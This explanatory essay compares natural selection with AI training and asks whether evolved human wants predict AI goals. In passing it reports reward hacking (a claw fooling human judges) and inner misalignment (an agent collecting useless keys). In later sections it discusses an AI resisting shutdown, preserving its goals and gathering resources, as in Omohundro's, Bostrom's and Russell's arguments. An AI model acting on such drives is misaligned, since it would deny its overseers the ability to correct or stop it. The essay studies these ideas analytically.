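# Can the evolution of human values predict how advanced AI systems will pursue goals?

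## What do evolution and AI training each select for?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they help organisms leave descendants. It shaped human brains as well as bodies, yet people seldom set out to spread their genes. They want food, love and status for their own sake, and many use contraception. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use a process that keeps whatever scores well, which has led some writers to ask whether AI systems, too, will pursue something other than the criterion used to train them. Hanada (2026) draws the comparison in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, writing that evolution "optimized" humans for leaving offspring but that humans act on pleasure, love and curiosity.

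Writers have used the evolution of human values to support opposite forecasts about AI. Some expect AI systems to drift away from what their developers trained them to do, or to compete for survival as organisms do. Others expect AI systems to have no drives at all because they never evolved. Most of these forecasts rely on one of two ideas from biology: that a useful means can become an end in itself, and that selection acts at several levels at once. Whether either idea applies to AI depends first on what natural selection and AI training each act on.

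### Natural selection and fitness

Darwin's process of natural selection occurs when the organisms in a population differ, parents pass some of those differences to their offspring, and some variants leave more offspring than others because food, nesting sites and mates are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey and is less likely to starve, so it raises more pups, which inherit its long legs. After enough generations, long legs are common. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: variation, differences in fitness between variants, and the inheritance of fitness. Philosophers have found exceptions to his conditions, but people still use conditions like these to decide whether the theory applies outside Darwin's subject, such as to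 the spread of cultural habits.

Population geneticists write the process as bookkeeping. Take a gene with two versions, *A* and *a*, whose shares of the population are $p$ and $q$. In the next generation the share of *A* is

$$p' = \frac{w_D p^2 + w_H pq}{w_D p^2 + 2 w_H pq + w_R q^2}$$

where $w_D$, $w_H$ and $w_R$ are the fitnesses of organisms with two copies of *A*, one copy and none. If these are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and *A* starts at 1% of the population, it stands at about 1.1% one generation later and keeps climbing until it has all but replaced its rival. (Other values give other results: if organisms with one copy of each version do best, both versions persist.) Wants and intentions appear nowhere in the formula. A desire can affect the outcome only by raising or lowering one of the $w$'s.

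Fitness is how well a heritable trait or gene spreads into later generations compared with its rivals. This definition has caused a long argument because, if biologists call an organism fit because it leaves many offspring, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a propensity. A fit animal may die without offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

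The average number of offspring is not enough to measure this propensity. An organism that has two offspring every year has the same average as one that alternates between one and three. But over two years the first line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the second by 1 × 3 = 3, so the steady line grows faster. There are so many complications like this that the philosopher Robert Brandon left one term in his definition of fitness unspecified, and biologists can fill it in only after studying the particular case. AI developers, by contrast, write down the formula for their objective before training starts.

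### Why a trait spread and what moves the animal now

The distinction between "proximate" and "ultimate" questions recurs throughout this topic. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces it to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who drew it in 1961. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism behind an animal's trait and how that mechanism develops. An ultimate explanation describes the trait's evolutionary history and the advantage that made it spread. Either explanation can be complete without including the other.

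Mayr's example was a warbler at his New Hampshire porch that began migrating south on the night of 25 August. The ultimate explanation is that earlier warblers that migrated had reproduced successfully. As *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* stresses in its account of Mayr, this explanation does not require the bird to have reproduction, or anything else, as a goal. The word "ultimate" misleadingly suggests a final aim, and Mayr himself later recommended "evolutionary" instead. *More on how and why*, a reply by Kevin Laland and his co-authors to their critics, would drop Mayr's wording but calls the underlying distinctions vital.

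Sweet taste has both a proximate and an ultimate explanation. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) describes the proximate mechanism, in which sugars touch receptor cells in the mouth, the cells turn a chemical signal into an electrical one, and nerves carry it to the brain. Newborn babies already show pleasure at sweet tastes. Children like stronger sugar solutions than their mothers do, and the liking for very concentrated sweetness fades in adolescence. The ultimate explanation is that sugar supplies calories and sweet things are rarely poisonous, so an ancestor who sought out sweetness would have eaten better and more safely. This explanation is an inference from what sugar does for a body, and it leaves much unexplained, such as why some people find strong sugar solutions unpleasant while for others nothing is too sweet.

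Sweetness is a proxy, a felt or measurable stand-in for something else that matters, in this case nutrition. It was reliable while sweetness came mostly from fruit and honey. People now refine sugar in bulk and manufacture sweeteners without calories, and *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* describes these sweeteners as decoupling taste from energy. Antifreeze, which is sweet and poisonous, causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs. Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for this kind of change, in which a system acts under conditions different from those that shaped it.

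### Wanting something for its own sake

An agent values something intrinsically if it wants that thing for its own sake, and instrumentally if it wants the thing because it leads to something else the agent wants. An agent can value the same thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

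Moral philosophers use "intrinsic value" in another sense, to mean what is good in itself whether or not anyone wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses this sense, but predicting behaviour requires only the psychological one. The entry finds intrinsic goods by asking "what's good about that?" until the answers run out, and the same method works for wants. Someone may want money to buy a house, and want the house to make her family comfortable. If asked why she wants her family to be comfortable, she may have no further answer.

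The end of this chain differs from an ultimate cause, though the two are easy to confuse because both come after a series of "why" questions. A child eats a peach because it is sweet, and any further reason she has is certainly not to spread her genes. Calories explain why humans like sweetness in the first place. Zero-calorie drinks help to show the difference, because a person can know that a drink contains no energy and still enjoy it. She therefore doesn't like sweetness merely as a means to get calories, even if calories are the reason the liking exists.

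Natural selection has no wants of its own. *Teleonomy* sets out Mayr's view that a migrating bird acts purposefully, whereas evolution follows no program towards a pre-set goal. When people say evolution "wanted" something, that is shorthand for which variants left descendants.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, had 175 billion of them. Training changes the weights in stages, which Hanada's notes describe.

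The first stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict human text. Given the opening of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training software then looks up the word that did come next and computes an error, or "loss", equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word. A network that gave the right word a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. Next comes gradient descent, a method that adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error:

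$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the loss and $\epsilon$ for the step size. The software repeats this step over an enormous amount of text.

The network learns grammar and facts because they help it predict text; nobody writes them in. The training text of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, happened to include sentences with a French phrase followed by its English translation, and a network that can translate will predict such sentences better. Hanada cites this as a case of a model learning a task its developers never set.

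A pretrained model continues text, and that can make it a poor assistant. Asked a question, it may produce a list of similar questions. Developers therefore usually train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and then move on to reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when a higher reward score follows it. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and the weights move so as to make high-scoring responses more probable. In the simplest version the direction of the step is the average, over the model's own responses, of

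$$R(x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is the reward. The second factor is the same quantity that drives pretraining. The difference is that the text now comes from the model itself and that each response counts in proportion to its reward. So gradient descent changes the weights in both stages. (Raising the reward and lowering its negative are the same operation.)

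The rewards can come from several sources. In one common method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. For mathematics, a reward can depend on the final answer alone or on each step of the reasoning. Judging each step takes a lot of labour. One project that Hanada describes collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model's output close to what it was before reinforcement learning, so this stage modifies a model already trained on human text. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international scientific assessment of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training, which includes this stage.

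### Objective, reward and goal

People use "goal" loosely for several parts of this process. The training objective is the score that training pushes the system to improve, such as prediction accuracy in pretraining or average reward in reinforcement learning. The reward signal is the number that a particular response receives. The learned goal is what the trained system's behaviour is actually directed at. "Goal" can also mean what the developers had in mind, which they may have failed to express in any formula.

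In the expression above, the reward multiplies a change to the weights, which strengthens whatever produced the response. The mathematics does not require the system to want reward, or even to represent it, although a system might come to do so.

One way AI training can go wrong is by rewarding the wrong behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment that used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw instead learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked as if it had a grip, and the human judges rewarded it. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

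In another experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, the scoring was sound. An agent in a simple game earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth picking up. When the experimenters then made keys more common than boxes, the agent still collected keys competently, though most were now useless. Such a mismatch between the training objective and the learned goal is called inner misalignment. It can stay hidden during training because, as long as boxes outnumbered keys, an agent that sought keys would have behaved much like one that sought to open boxes. Researchers disagree about whether human values are themselves an example of inner misalignment.

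It is harder to say what a learned goal is. Ngo and colleagues reserve the term "internally-represented goals" for systems that consistently choose behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured outcome. In 2022 they considered it an open question how far existing networks did this. A looser definition requires only that the behaviour tends towards something, but it is debatable whether a network that has only been pretrained has a goal even in this sense.

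### Three tests for an evolutionary model

The usual comparison between evolution and AI training likens fitness to the training objective and human wants to learned goals. The reward signal has no equally obvious counterpart, because pleasure reinforces behaviour within one lifetime while selection works across many. Such a comparison can be illuminating and still predict badly, so it should pass three tests before anyone relies on it to forecast AI behaviour.

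One condition for predicting AI behavior from human evolution is that the process that produced the effect in humans must also be present in AI training. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) directly compares the two processes, describing gradient descent as a selective force that strengthens weight patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest, much as natural selection refines traits in a population. At that level of generality, the two do look alike. But suppose humans came to enjoy sweetness for itself because genes change too slowly to guide individual meals, so a fixed liking had to guide them instead. A forecast about AI would then depend on whether training has a similar limit, which the general likeness would not establish.

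The model should also predict something that its rivals do not. A system that resists being switched off could provide a test. The resistance should continue after it stops helping with the system's task if staying in operation has become an end in itself, but fade if staying in operation is only a means. Predicting that trained systems will sometimes misbehave doesn't help, because badly designed rewards or imitation of human text would lead us to expect the same without any reference to evolution. The key-collecting agent also helps little, since anyone who noticed that keys always led to reward in training could have guessed the result.

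Finally, the predictions must have come true, and checking this raises the same problem as defining fitness. If an observer infers a system's learned goal from whatever the system just did, then "it pursues its learned goal" can never be false. Philosophers avoided this problem with fitness by treating it as a disposition. A learned goal can be treated the same way, by estimating it under one set of conditions and using it to predict behaviour under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in connection with Darwin that showing something to be explicable is different from explaining it. An evolutionary story fitted to an AI experiment after the results are in shows only that the results are explicable. A forecast published beforehand counts for more, provided that failed forecasts are counted too.

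## How did means to survival become ends in themselves?

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) treat it as a puzzle for economics that people get satisfaction from things other than leaving descendants, even though descendants are what counts in evolution. They answer that an animal that wanted only to leave as many descendants as possible, and chose its meals and mates accordingly, would have to understand the world far more fully than any animal does to do better than one that also likes steak. Writers in cybernetics and computer science have given versions of the same answer.

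### Wants as stored conclusions

Suppose a woman wanted fatty food only as a means to something else. Before eating, she would have to know that fat is rich in energy, that her body will need the energy, and that looking for other food wouldn't be worth the effort. Someone who finds fat delicious eats it without working any of this out. Love for a child saves effort in the same way. A father who loves his baby gets up at three in the morning to feed her without considering what her survival would achieve.

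On this view, an intrinsic value is an instrumental value that an individual inherits instead of having to work out. Such values arose by trial and error over many generations, as animals with less useful wants left fewer descendants. An individual can therefore want something for its own sake without knowing why wanting it was useful.

The psychologist Donald Campbell stated the idea more carefully with his term "vicarious selector". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) illustrates it with an animal that bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. If animals could not taste bitterness, natural selection would act by killing those that swallowed poisonous berries. The taste is a proxy for natural selection because it makes the animal reject the berry before the poison can kill it.

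Campbell applied the same idea to knowledge. In Principia Cybernetica Web's summary of his framework, an organism's earliest trials are blind, but what it retains from them screens later trials before the environment does. He described these selectors as a nested hierarchy. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine stepping into it can avoid it before getting hurt. In Heylighen's account, selectors that evolved later tend to be more abstract and to let the organism anticipate events further ahead, while the older ones still operate beneath them.

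Heylighen also stresses that no part of this system combines everything into one score. Taste, fear, fatigue and attachment each deal with their own part of the animal's situation, and they can conflict. A person therefore has many intrinsic values, which need not fit together, and does not derive them from a master goal of survival.

Natural selection removes animals whose proxies regularly mislead them, so the selectors have become more refined over time. But it works only on mistakes that were common enough in the past to affect which animals left descendants.

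### When a taste does better than a calculation

A small calculation shows when a stored want is worth having. Let good food be worth 10 units to an animal and let bad food cost it 6. One animal eats whatever is sweet, in a place where sweet food is good 90% of the time. Its average return per meal is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 6 = 8.4$$

A second animal has no taste for sweetness and instead works out what each food would do for its body. Assume, generously, that it always finds good food, but that the time, energy and exposure to predators this takes reduce its benefit by $c$. It then gets $10 - c$, so the animal with the taste does better whenever $c$ is more than 1.6.

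Now let the environment change so that sweet food is good only 40% of the time. The taste returns 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 0.4, and calculation is better whenever $c$ is below 9.6. In general, if sweetness is a correct guide with probability $a$, the taste wins when

$$c > 16(1-a)$$

If $c$ is 5, the sweet-eater is 3.4 units ahead at every meal before the distribution shift and 4.6 units behind after it. The taste does not fade when this happens. Sweet food is as pleasant as it was, and the animal has to find out about the change in some other way, if it can. (Below 37.5% accuracy it would do better to leave sweet food alone.)

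However, an animal that can calculate need not do so at every meal. It could work out once that sweet food is usually good and remember this for thousands of meals. Saving effort therefore explains why animals use shortcuts, but not why the shortcut should be a desire, since a remembered belief would save just as much effort. If a distribution shift meant that sweet food no longer nourished, an animal that learned this would lose the belief but might still like the taste, as people do with zero-calorie drinks.

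### Why a liking and not a belief

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust the strength of a liking quite easily. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, those with the more useful liking leave more descendants, however complicated the route from carrots to offspring. Many more mutations would have to come out right to give an animal inborn knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those effects bear on reproduction. Humans do seem to have some inborn knowledge of basic grammar, but a fairly complete description of basic grammar can fit in a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands.

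The animal also could not learn these things for itself, because it has too few offspring, and has them too late, to find out by experience which foods lead to healthy births. Samuelson and Swinkels credit the economist Arthur Robson with a related point, that an animal rewarded only by descendants would learn from a tiny sample, while one that also enjoys certain nutrients gets feedback every day. Some of what the animal did learn would mislead it. If food had always been abundant, it could reasonably conclude that it didn't need its appetite, but even many generations of plenty do not rule out a famine next year, and without an appetite it might starve. A liking for food that does not depend on the animal's beliefs helps it avoid this mistake.

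Their model makes this exact. An animal can take an option, such as eating, or leave it. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability $p$, and if it doesn't, with probability $q$. It cannot observe these probabilities directly, but it gets signals about them and forms an estimate $\delta$ of the difference $p - q$. Success gives it a utility of 1, and the act of eating gives it an extra utility $y$, whatever happens afterwards. It eats when

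$$y + \delta > 0$$

If $y$ is zero, the animal eats only because it thinks eating will help it reproduce. A positive $y$ means that it enjoys food as such. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of $y$ that maximises fitness satisfies

$$E[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0$$

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good for it. If it reads its signals correctly, its own estimate is zero in those cases, so the best $y$ is zero and it should take no pleasure in the act of eating. That pleasure is useful when the animal misjudges cases where the two options are about equally good.

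In one of the paper's examples, $p$ varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it perfectly. The value of $q$ is always one third, but the animal does not know this, and its signal about $q$ is pure noise. With no pleasure in eating, it succeeds half the time, no better than if it ate at every opportunity. The best $y$ is one third, and working through the probabilities gives a success rate of about 52.5%. An animal that knew the true value of $q$ would reach 55.6%, so pleasure in eating makes up for only part of the animal's ignorance.

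The strength of a want is therefore a poor guide to its evolutionary importance. A want's strength depends on how much the animal fails to understand, in marginal cases, about an action's consequences. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship, however vital courtship is. The urge to blink is so strong that people can't resist it for long, presumably because they almost never have good information that they shouldn't blink.

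The same reasoning applies to temptation. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a particular hunt, but his judgment that he can safely skip a meal is much less reliable, because a famine could follow. He would therefore do better to rely on his beliefs when deciding whether to hunt than when deciding whether to eat a steak in front of him. A moderate liking for steak, combined with discomfort at leaving one uneaten, would produce this behavior. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. They accept that modern abundance makes overeating worse, but argue that the inner conflict would have been useful in the ancestral environment too, so wants that seem irrational don't always result from a change in environment.

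All of this assumes that selection can tune an animal's likings more easily than it can tune the animal's reasoning to each kind of situation. That is plausible for animals. The model also assumes that selection reaches the best value of $y$, which requires conditions to stay the same for long enough.

### The optimal reward problem

Computer scientists have set up the same question so that they can run it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate two things that reinforcement learning usually treats as one: the score by which an outsider judges an agent's life, which they call fitness, and the internal reward that the agent itself learns from. They then ask which internal reward leads to the highest fitness:

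$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(R),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is an agent with a particular way of learning and particular limits. It spends its life in an environment $E$, drawn at random from a range of environments $P$, and learns from the reward $R$. This produces a history $h$ with fitness $F(h)$. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, call the search for $R^*$ the optimal reward problem. Fitness is itself a candidate for $R$, so the best reward can never do worse than rewarding the agent for fitness directly, but tests are needed to show whether any other reward does better.

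Singh and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world with two boxes, placed in different corners for different agents. A closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. Fitness was the number of meals in a life of 20,000 steps. The boxes were always empty for the first half of that life. They tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, but it also penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half-open than in any other situation. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which looks much like play. By the time food appeared, they had learned where the boxes were, and they ate from both in turn. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

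Boxes are worth opening in every one of these environments, and the best reward function has that fact built in. Each agent has to learn where the boxes are, because their location differs from one life to the next. Inherited wants are therefore well suited to encoding what stays the same across lives. But such a want can be too strong. Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, and those agents did not stop to eat.

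In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) put a human designer in the place of evolution and asked when the designer should give an agent goals that differ from the designer's own. Most of their experiments simulate a bird hunting worms on a grid, and the designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

In one experiment, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. They gave it one reward for worms and another for actions it had not taken lately in the same situation, a simple form of curiosity, and searched for the best mixture of the two. An agent that could not plan at all acted at random, so no reward made any difference. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a route to a worm, so the reward for worms alone was optimal. At depths in between, the curiosity reward helped greatly, and at some of them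 it improved performance at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

Other experiments limited what the agent could perceive or represent. In one, the agent could see a worm only after reaching its square. In another, the middle of the grid was a dark room with two squares that the agent's sensors could not tell apart. In a third, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and the agent's model of the world could not represent this. For the dark room and the fan, the researchers added a reward that could penalise visits to places where the agent's predictions had been failing. The table shows their results, converted to worms eaten per 10,000 steps.

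| Simulated world | Random behaviour | Reward for worms only | Best internal reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 60 | fewer than 1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The reference agent in the hidden-worm world keeps track of where it has already looked. In the other two worlds, the reference is the best agent that takes the long way round. In the hidden-worm world, the agent that cared only about worms did far worse than one that moved at random. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food in places where it had once eaten. Adding curiosity fixed most of this problem without correcting the model. Likewise, the agent with the best reward in the dark-room world never learned to cross the room, but developed an aversion to it and walked around it.

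The researchers also moved the dark-room reward, unchanged, to the world with the fan. It yielded 782 worms there, compared with 806 for the reward they had tuned for that world. So a stored want does not always fail when conditions change. An aversion to places one predicts badly helps with more kinds of trouble than a taste for sugar does. But the two worlds are very similar, and Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary.

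Only one of their five experiments used a task they had not built themselves. The agent had to swing a jointed arm until its tip rose above a line, and a reward for the tip's height helped at every setting but the coarsest. In all five experiments, the researchers chose the ingredients of the internal reward by intuition, expecting them to help. The results establish that a limited agent can serve a goal better by pursuing something else, but they leave open whether a blind process would find the right thing to pursue.

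Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without any limits would gain nothing from an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal. The planner with eight steps of foresight fits this, but it is one case and they offer no proof. (Some writers go further and predict that a sufficiently capable AI would have no use for intrinsic values.)

### Coming to want something within one lifetime

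Processes other than selection could also turn a means into an end. Many things people want, such as money or a particular job, are too recent or too personal for inherited likings to explain.

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all motivation comes from a few bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Anything that regularly precedes the satisfaction of a need becomes rewarding in its own right, a process called secondary reinforcement. If a light always comes on before food arrives, a rat will work to turn on the light. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the value function, which estimates how much reward tends to follow each situation. The agent keeps updating these estimates and moves towards situations where they are high, even though it receives no reward until later.

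Secondary reinforcement cannot explain everything Hull wanted it to. Singh and colleagues review evidence that hungry rats sometimes explore a new space before eating, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to food. Most importantly, a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the original reward keeps following it fairly often. A rat eventually stops working for a light that is no longer followed by food. The appeal of exploring does not wear off in this way, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it is inborn.

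This fading, which psychologists call extinction, challenges the idea that learned means routinely become ends. If a means loses its appeal once it stops bringing rewards, it was still only a means. In 1937 Gordon Allport argued that some motives nevertheless become independent of their origins, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples was a man who went to sea to earn a living and still longed for the sea after he had become a wealthy banker and no longer needed the wages.

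Allport's example of a former sailor, now a banker, who still longs for the sea is persuasive as description, but more than one process could produce that longing. It may have survived because a banker who lives inland seldom has the experience that would extinguish it, which is going to sea repeatedly and getting nothing from it. Or he may always have been disposed to enjoy things he found at sea, such as novelty, skill and company. In that case, the need for wages introduced him to something he was already disposed to value, and no means became an end. Both explanations must fail before his longing shows that the sea became valuable to him purely because it had once been useful.

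Money is a popular but weaker example, because a rich man who seems to want more money for itself also keeps spending some of it, so it is still paired with other rewards. Nor does every learned means become an end. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to like.

An inborn liking should therefore persist, as the liking for sweetness does, even through a lifetime of evidence that it no longer serves its old function. But a learned liking should usually weaken once the reward stops, provided the person keeps encountering the situation and learning from it.

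### Are all intrinsic values really instrumental?

Some people go further and argue that if every intrinsic value began as a shortcut to survival or reproduction, then intrinsic values are really instrumental values, and anyone clever enough could restate each one as a means to those ends. On this view, a father's love is a strategy for raising offspring.

The argument confuses the ultimate explanation of a desire with the agent's own reason for acting. An instrumental desire depends on a belief about what its object leads to, and it normally disappears when the belief does. A man who takes cod liver oil for his bones stops when his doctor persuades him that it doesn't help them. Parental love does not depend on such a belief. Adoptive parents generally know that their children do not carry their genes, and they still love them.

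The calculation of fitness might be unconscious. If so, wants should follow the facts about fitness even when people can't say why. To some extent they do, since food is more appealing to someone who is hungry. But P. T. Young, who studied how animals choose their food, argued that they seek foods they like rather than foods they need. Berridge (2014), in *P. T. Young and the Hedonic Control of Eating*, explains that Young thought a bodily need does not control eating directly but can change what the animal likes. If Young was right, hunger can affect eating in this way without a hidden estimate of fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels give a reason to expect this, because in their model an animal that could make that estimate correctly would have no use for liking some foods more than others.

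Singh and colleagues come close to the stronger claim when they write that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. But their continuum measures how directly a rewarding activity contributes to fitness, with sex near one end and childhood play further off. They add that, strictly speaking, all inborn rewards could count as intrinsic, because even sex only predicts evolutionary success. So the same facts that lead some people to call every value instrumental could also support calling every inborn value intrinsic. These facts describe how directly satisfying a want contributes to fitness, which doesn't settle what the animal is after.

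It is also too easy to find a function for a value. Art, for example, could direct attention, attract mates or bind a community together. If any benefit to a person, a family or a whole nation will do, no value could be evidence against the theory. Some wants may be side effects of others, with no function of their own. To be testable, an account has to do more than assert that some function must exist. It could predict, for example, that a want should be strong where individuals judge borderline cases badly.

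## Would a highly capable AI need values of its own?

If intrinsic values only save an animal the work of calculating, an agent that can calculate easily should be able to do without them. Some writers conclude that an AI with ample computing power would not need love or any other attachment. In their view, it would treat every person and principle as a means, and change its plans whenever its calculations favored different ones.

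This would be bad for humans. People cooperate partly because they share needs and can often help one another while losing little themselves. A hunter who has killed more than he can eat before the meat spoils loses nothing by giving some away. An AI that needs no food has fewer such reasons to cooperate, and would do so with humans only while it would lose more from conflict than from cooperation.

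### What remains when calculation is free

If the animal in the earlier food example loses nothing by calculating, so that $c = 0$, it gets 10 units per meal while the sweet-eater gets 8.4. The taste for sweetness is now a handicap. Calculation can replace this taste, which was a proxy, but it leaves in place the value the taste stood for, because the sum still counts good food as a gain of 10 units and bad food as a loss of 6, and the animal did not get those figures by calculating.

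Perhaps nourishment matters only because it keeps the animal alive. Then its value depends on the value of survival, and if survival matters only because it leads to offspring, survival's value depends on that of offspring. The chain either never ends, runs in a circle, or stops at something the agent wants for its own sake. A circle doesn't determine how much anything in it is worth. If money is worth exactly as much as the power it buys, and power exactly as much as the money it brings in, both could have any value, including zero.

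Decision theorists write the expected utility of an act $A$ as

$$EU(A)=\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W)$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that the world turns out in way $W$ if the agent performs $A$, and $D(W)$ is how much the agent wants that outcome. More computing power improves the estimates of $P_A$. It does not supply $D$. If an agent wanted nothing in particular, $D$ would equal some constant $k$ for every outcome, and since the probabilities add up to one, every act would have expected utility $k$. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence*, such an agent has no more reason to do one thing than another.

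The prediction about conflict has the same gap. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so conflict can be less costly to an AI than cooperation only if the AI already prefers some outcomes to others. An AI that got rid of humans to gain power would want either the power itself or something it planned to use the power for.

Even if this objection is right, an AI with a great deal of computing power might manage with one or two final goals (things it wants for their own sake) and few of the proxies that guide animals. But if it started out with many final goals, it would use those same goals to decide whether to drop any. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to protect them. He adds that an agent might still discard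 part of its goals if storing and processing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. An AI with plentiful computing power would have less reason to do this, so it should find its values easier to keep.

Another of Bostrom's exceptions suggests that intrinsic values can do more than save computation. An agent that keeps promises only when it benefits from doing so is a risky partner. No matter how fast it can calculate, such an agent could gain by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others verify the change.

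None of this shows that every intelligent system must have final goals. Most existing technology works without wanting anything, and Gallow asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic in the same way, but then sets the question aside. The regress applies only to systems that choose actions as means to an end.

### Why calculation is never free

The prediction also assumes that an AI could have enough computing power to calculate everything. Heylighen, in his August 2026 paper, gives reasons to think that no machine ever will. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. To compare every possible game, the player would have to examine about

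$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. This is a combinatorial explosion, in which every further step multiplies the number of possibilities. Faster machines help surprisingly little. Looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a computer a thousand times faster sees only about two moves further. For a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and outside games and texts nobody can even list everything that might happen next. AI researchers call the general difficulty the frame problem, because an agent has to put a frame around what is relevant and ignore the rest.

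Heylighen uses the frame problem to argue against the idea of a machine that subordinates everything to one goal, such as making paperclips. A machine that set out to eliminate every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs as well as people. Replacing wooden parts with metal ones would stop the termites, but the metal could rust. No agent could finish this work, so Heylighen concludes that a machine could not accumulate the power the scenario requires.

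Heylighen's argument refutes exhaustive search, but not goal-directed AI. He himself describes how heuristics, or rules of thumb, limit a search to promising options. Chess programs aim only to win, and they beat the best human players while examining a tiny fraction of possible games. An agent can also deal with one obstacle without dealing with all of them. For example, a machine that learns from an email that an engineer will switch it off tomorrow does not have to plan for unrelated obstacles before it responds.

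The frame problem may even make general-purpose means more attractive. A traveller who can't plan her journey in detail takes money, because it will help with problems she couldn't foresee and pack for.

So $c$ never reaches zero, and capable AI systems will go on using stand-ins for full calculation. But these stand-ins need not be final values. Many chess programs have evaluated positions partly by counting pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns. These piece values are estimates of what helps to win, and a program overrides them when it has better information, such as when it finds a forced checkmate that requires giving up the queen.

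Heylighen separately argues that language models avoid the explosion by choosing plausible next words, and that what counts as plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote the training text. He therefore expects that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human bodies as raw material. This is a reason to expect limits on a model's plans as long as plausibility guides them, but a weaker one when developers have trained the model further by rewarding results.

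### Survival as a means to almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources.

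An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. This reasoning doesn't depend on evolution. In a 2019 public debate, which Parlons Futur reposted, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that has no survival instinct and whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it no longer exists.

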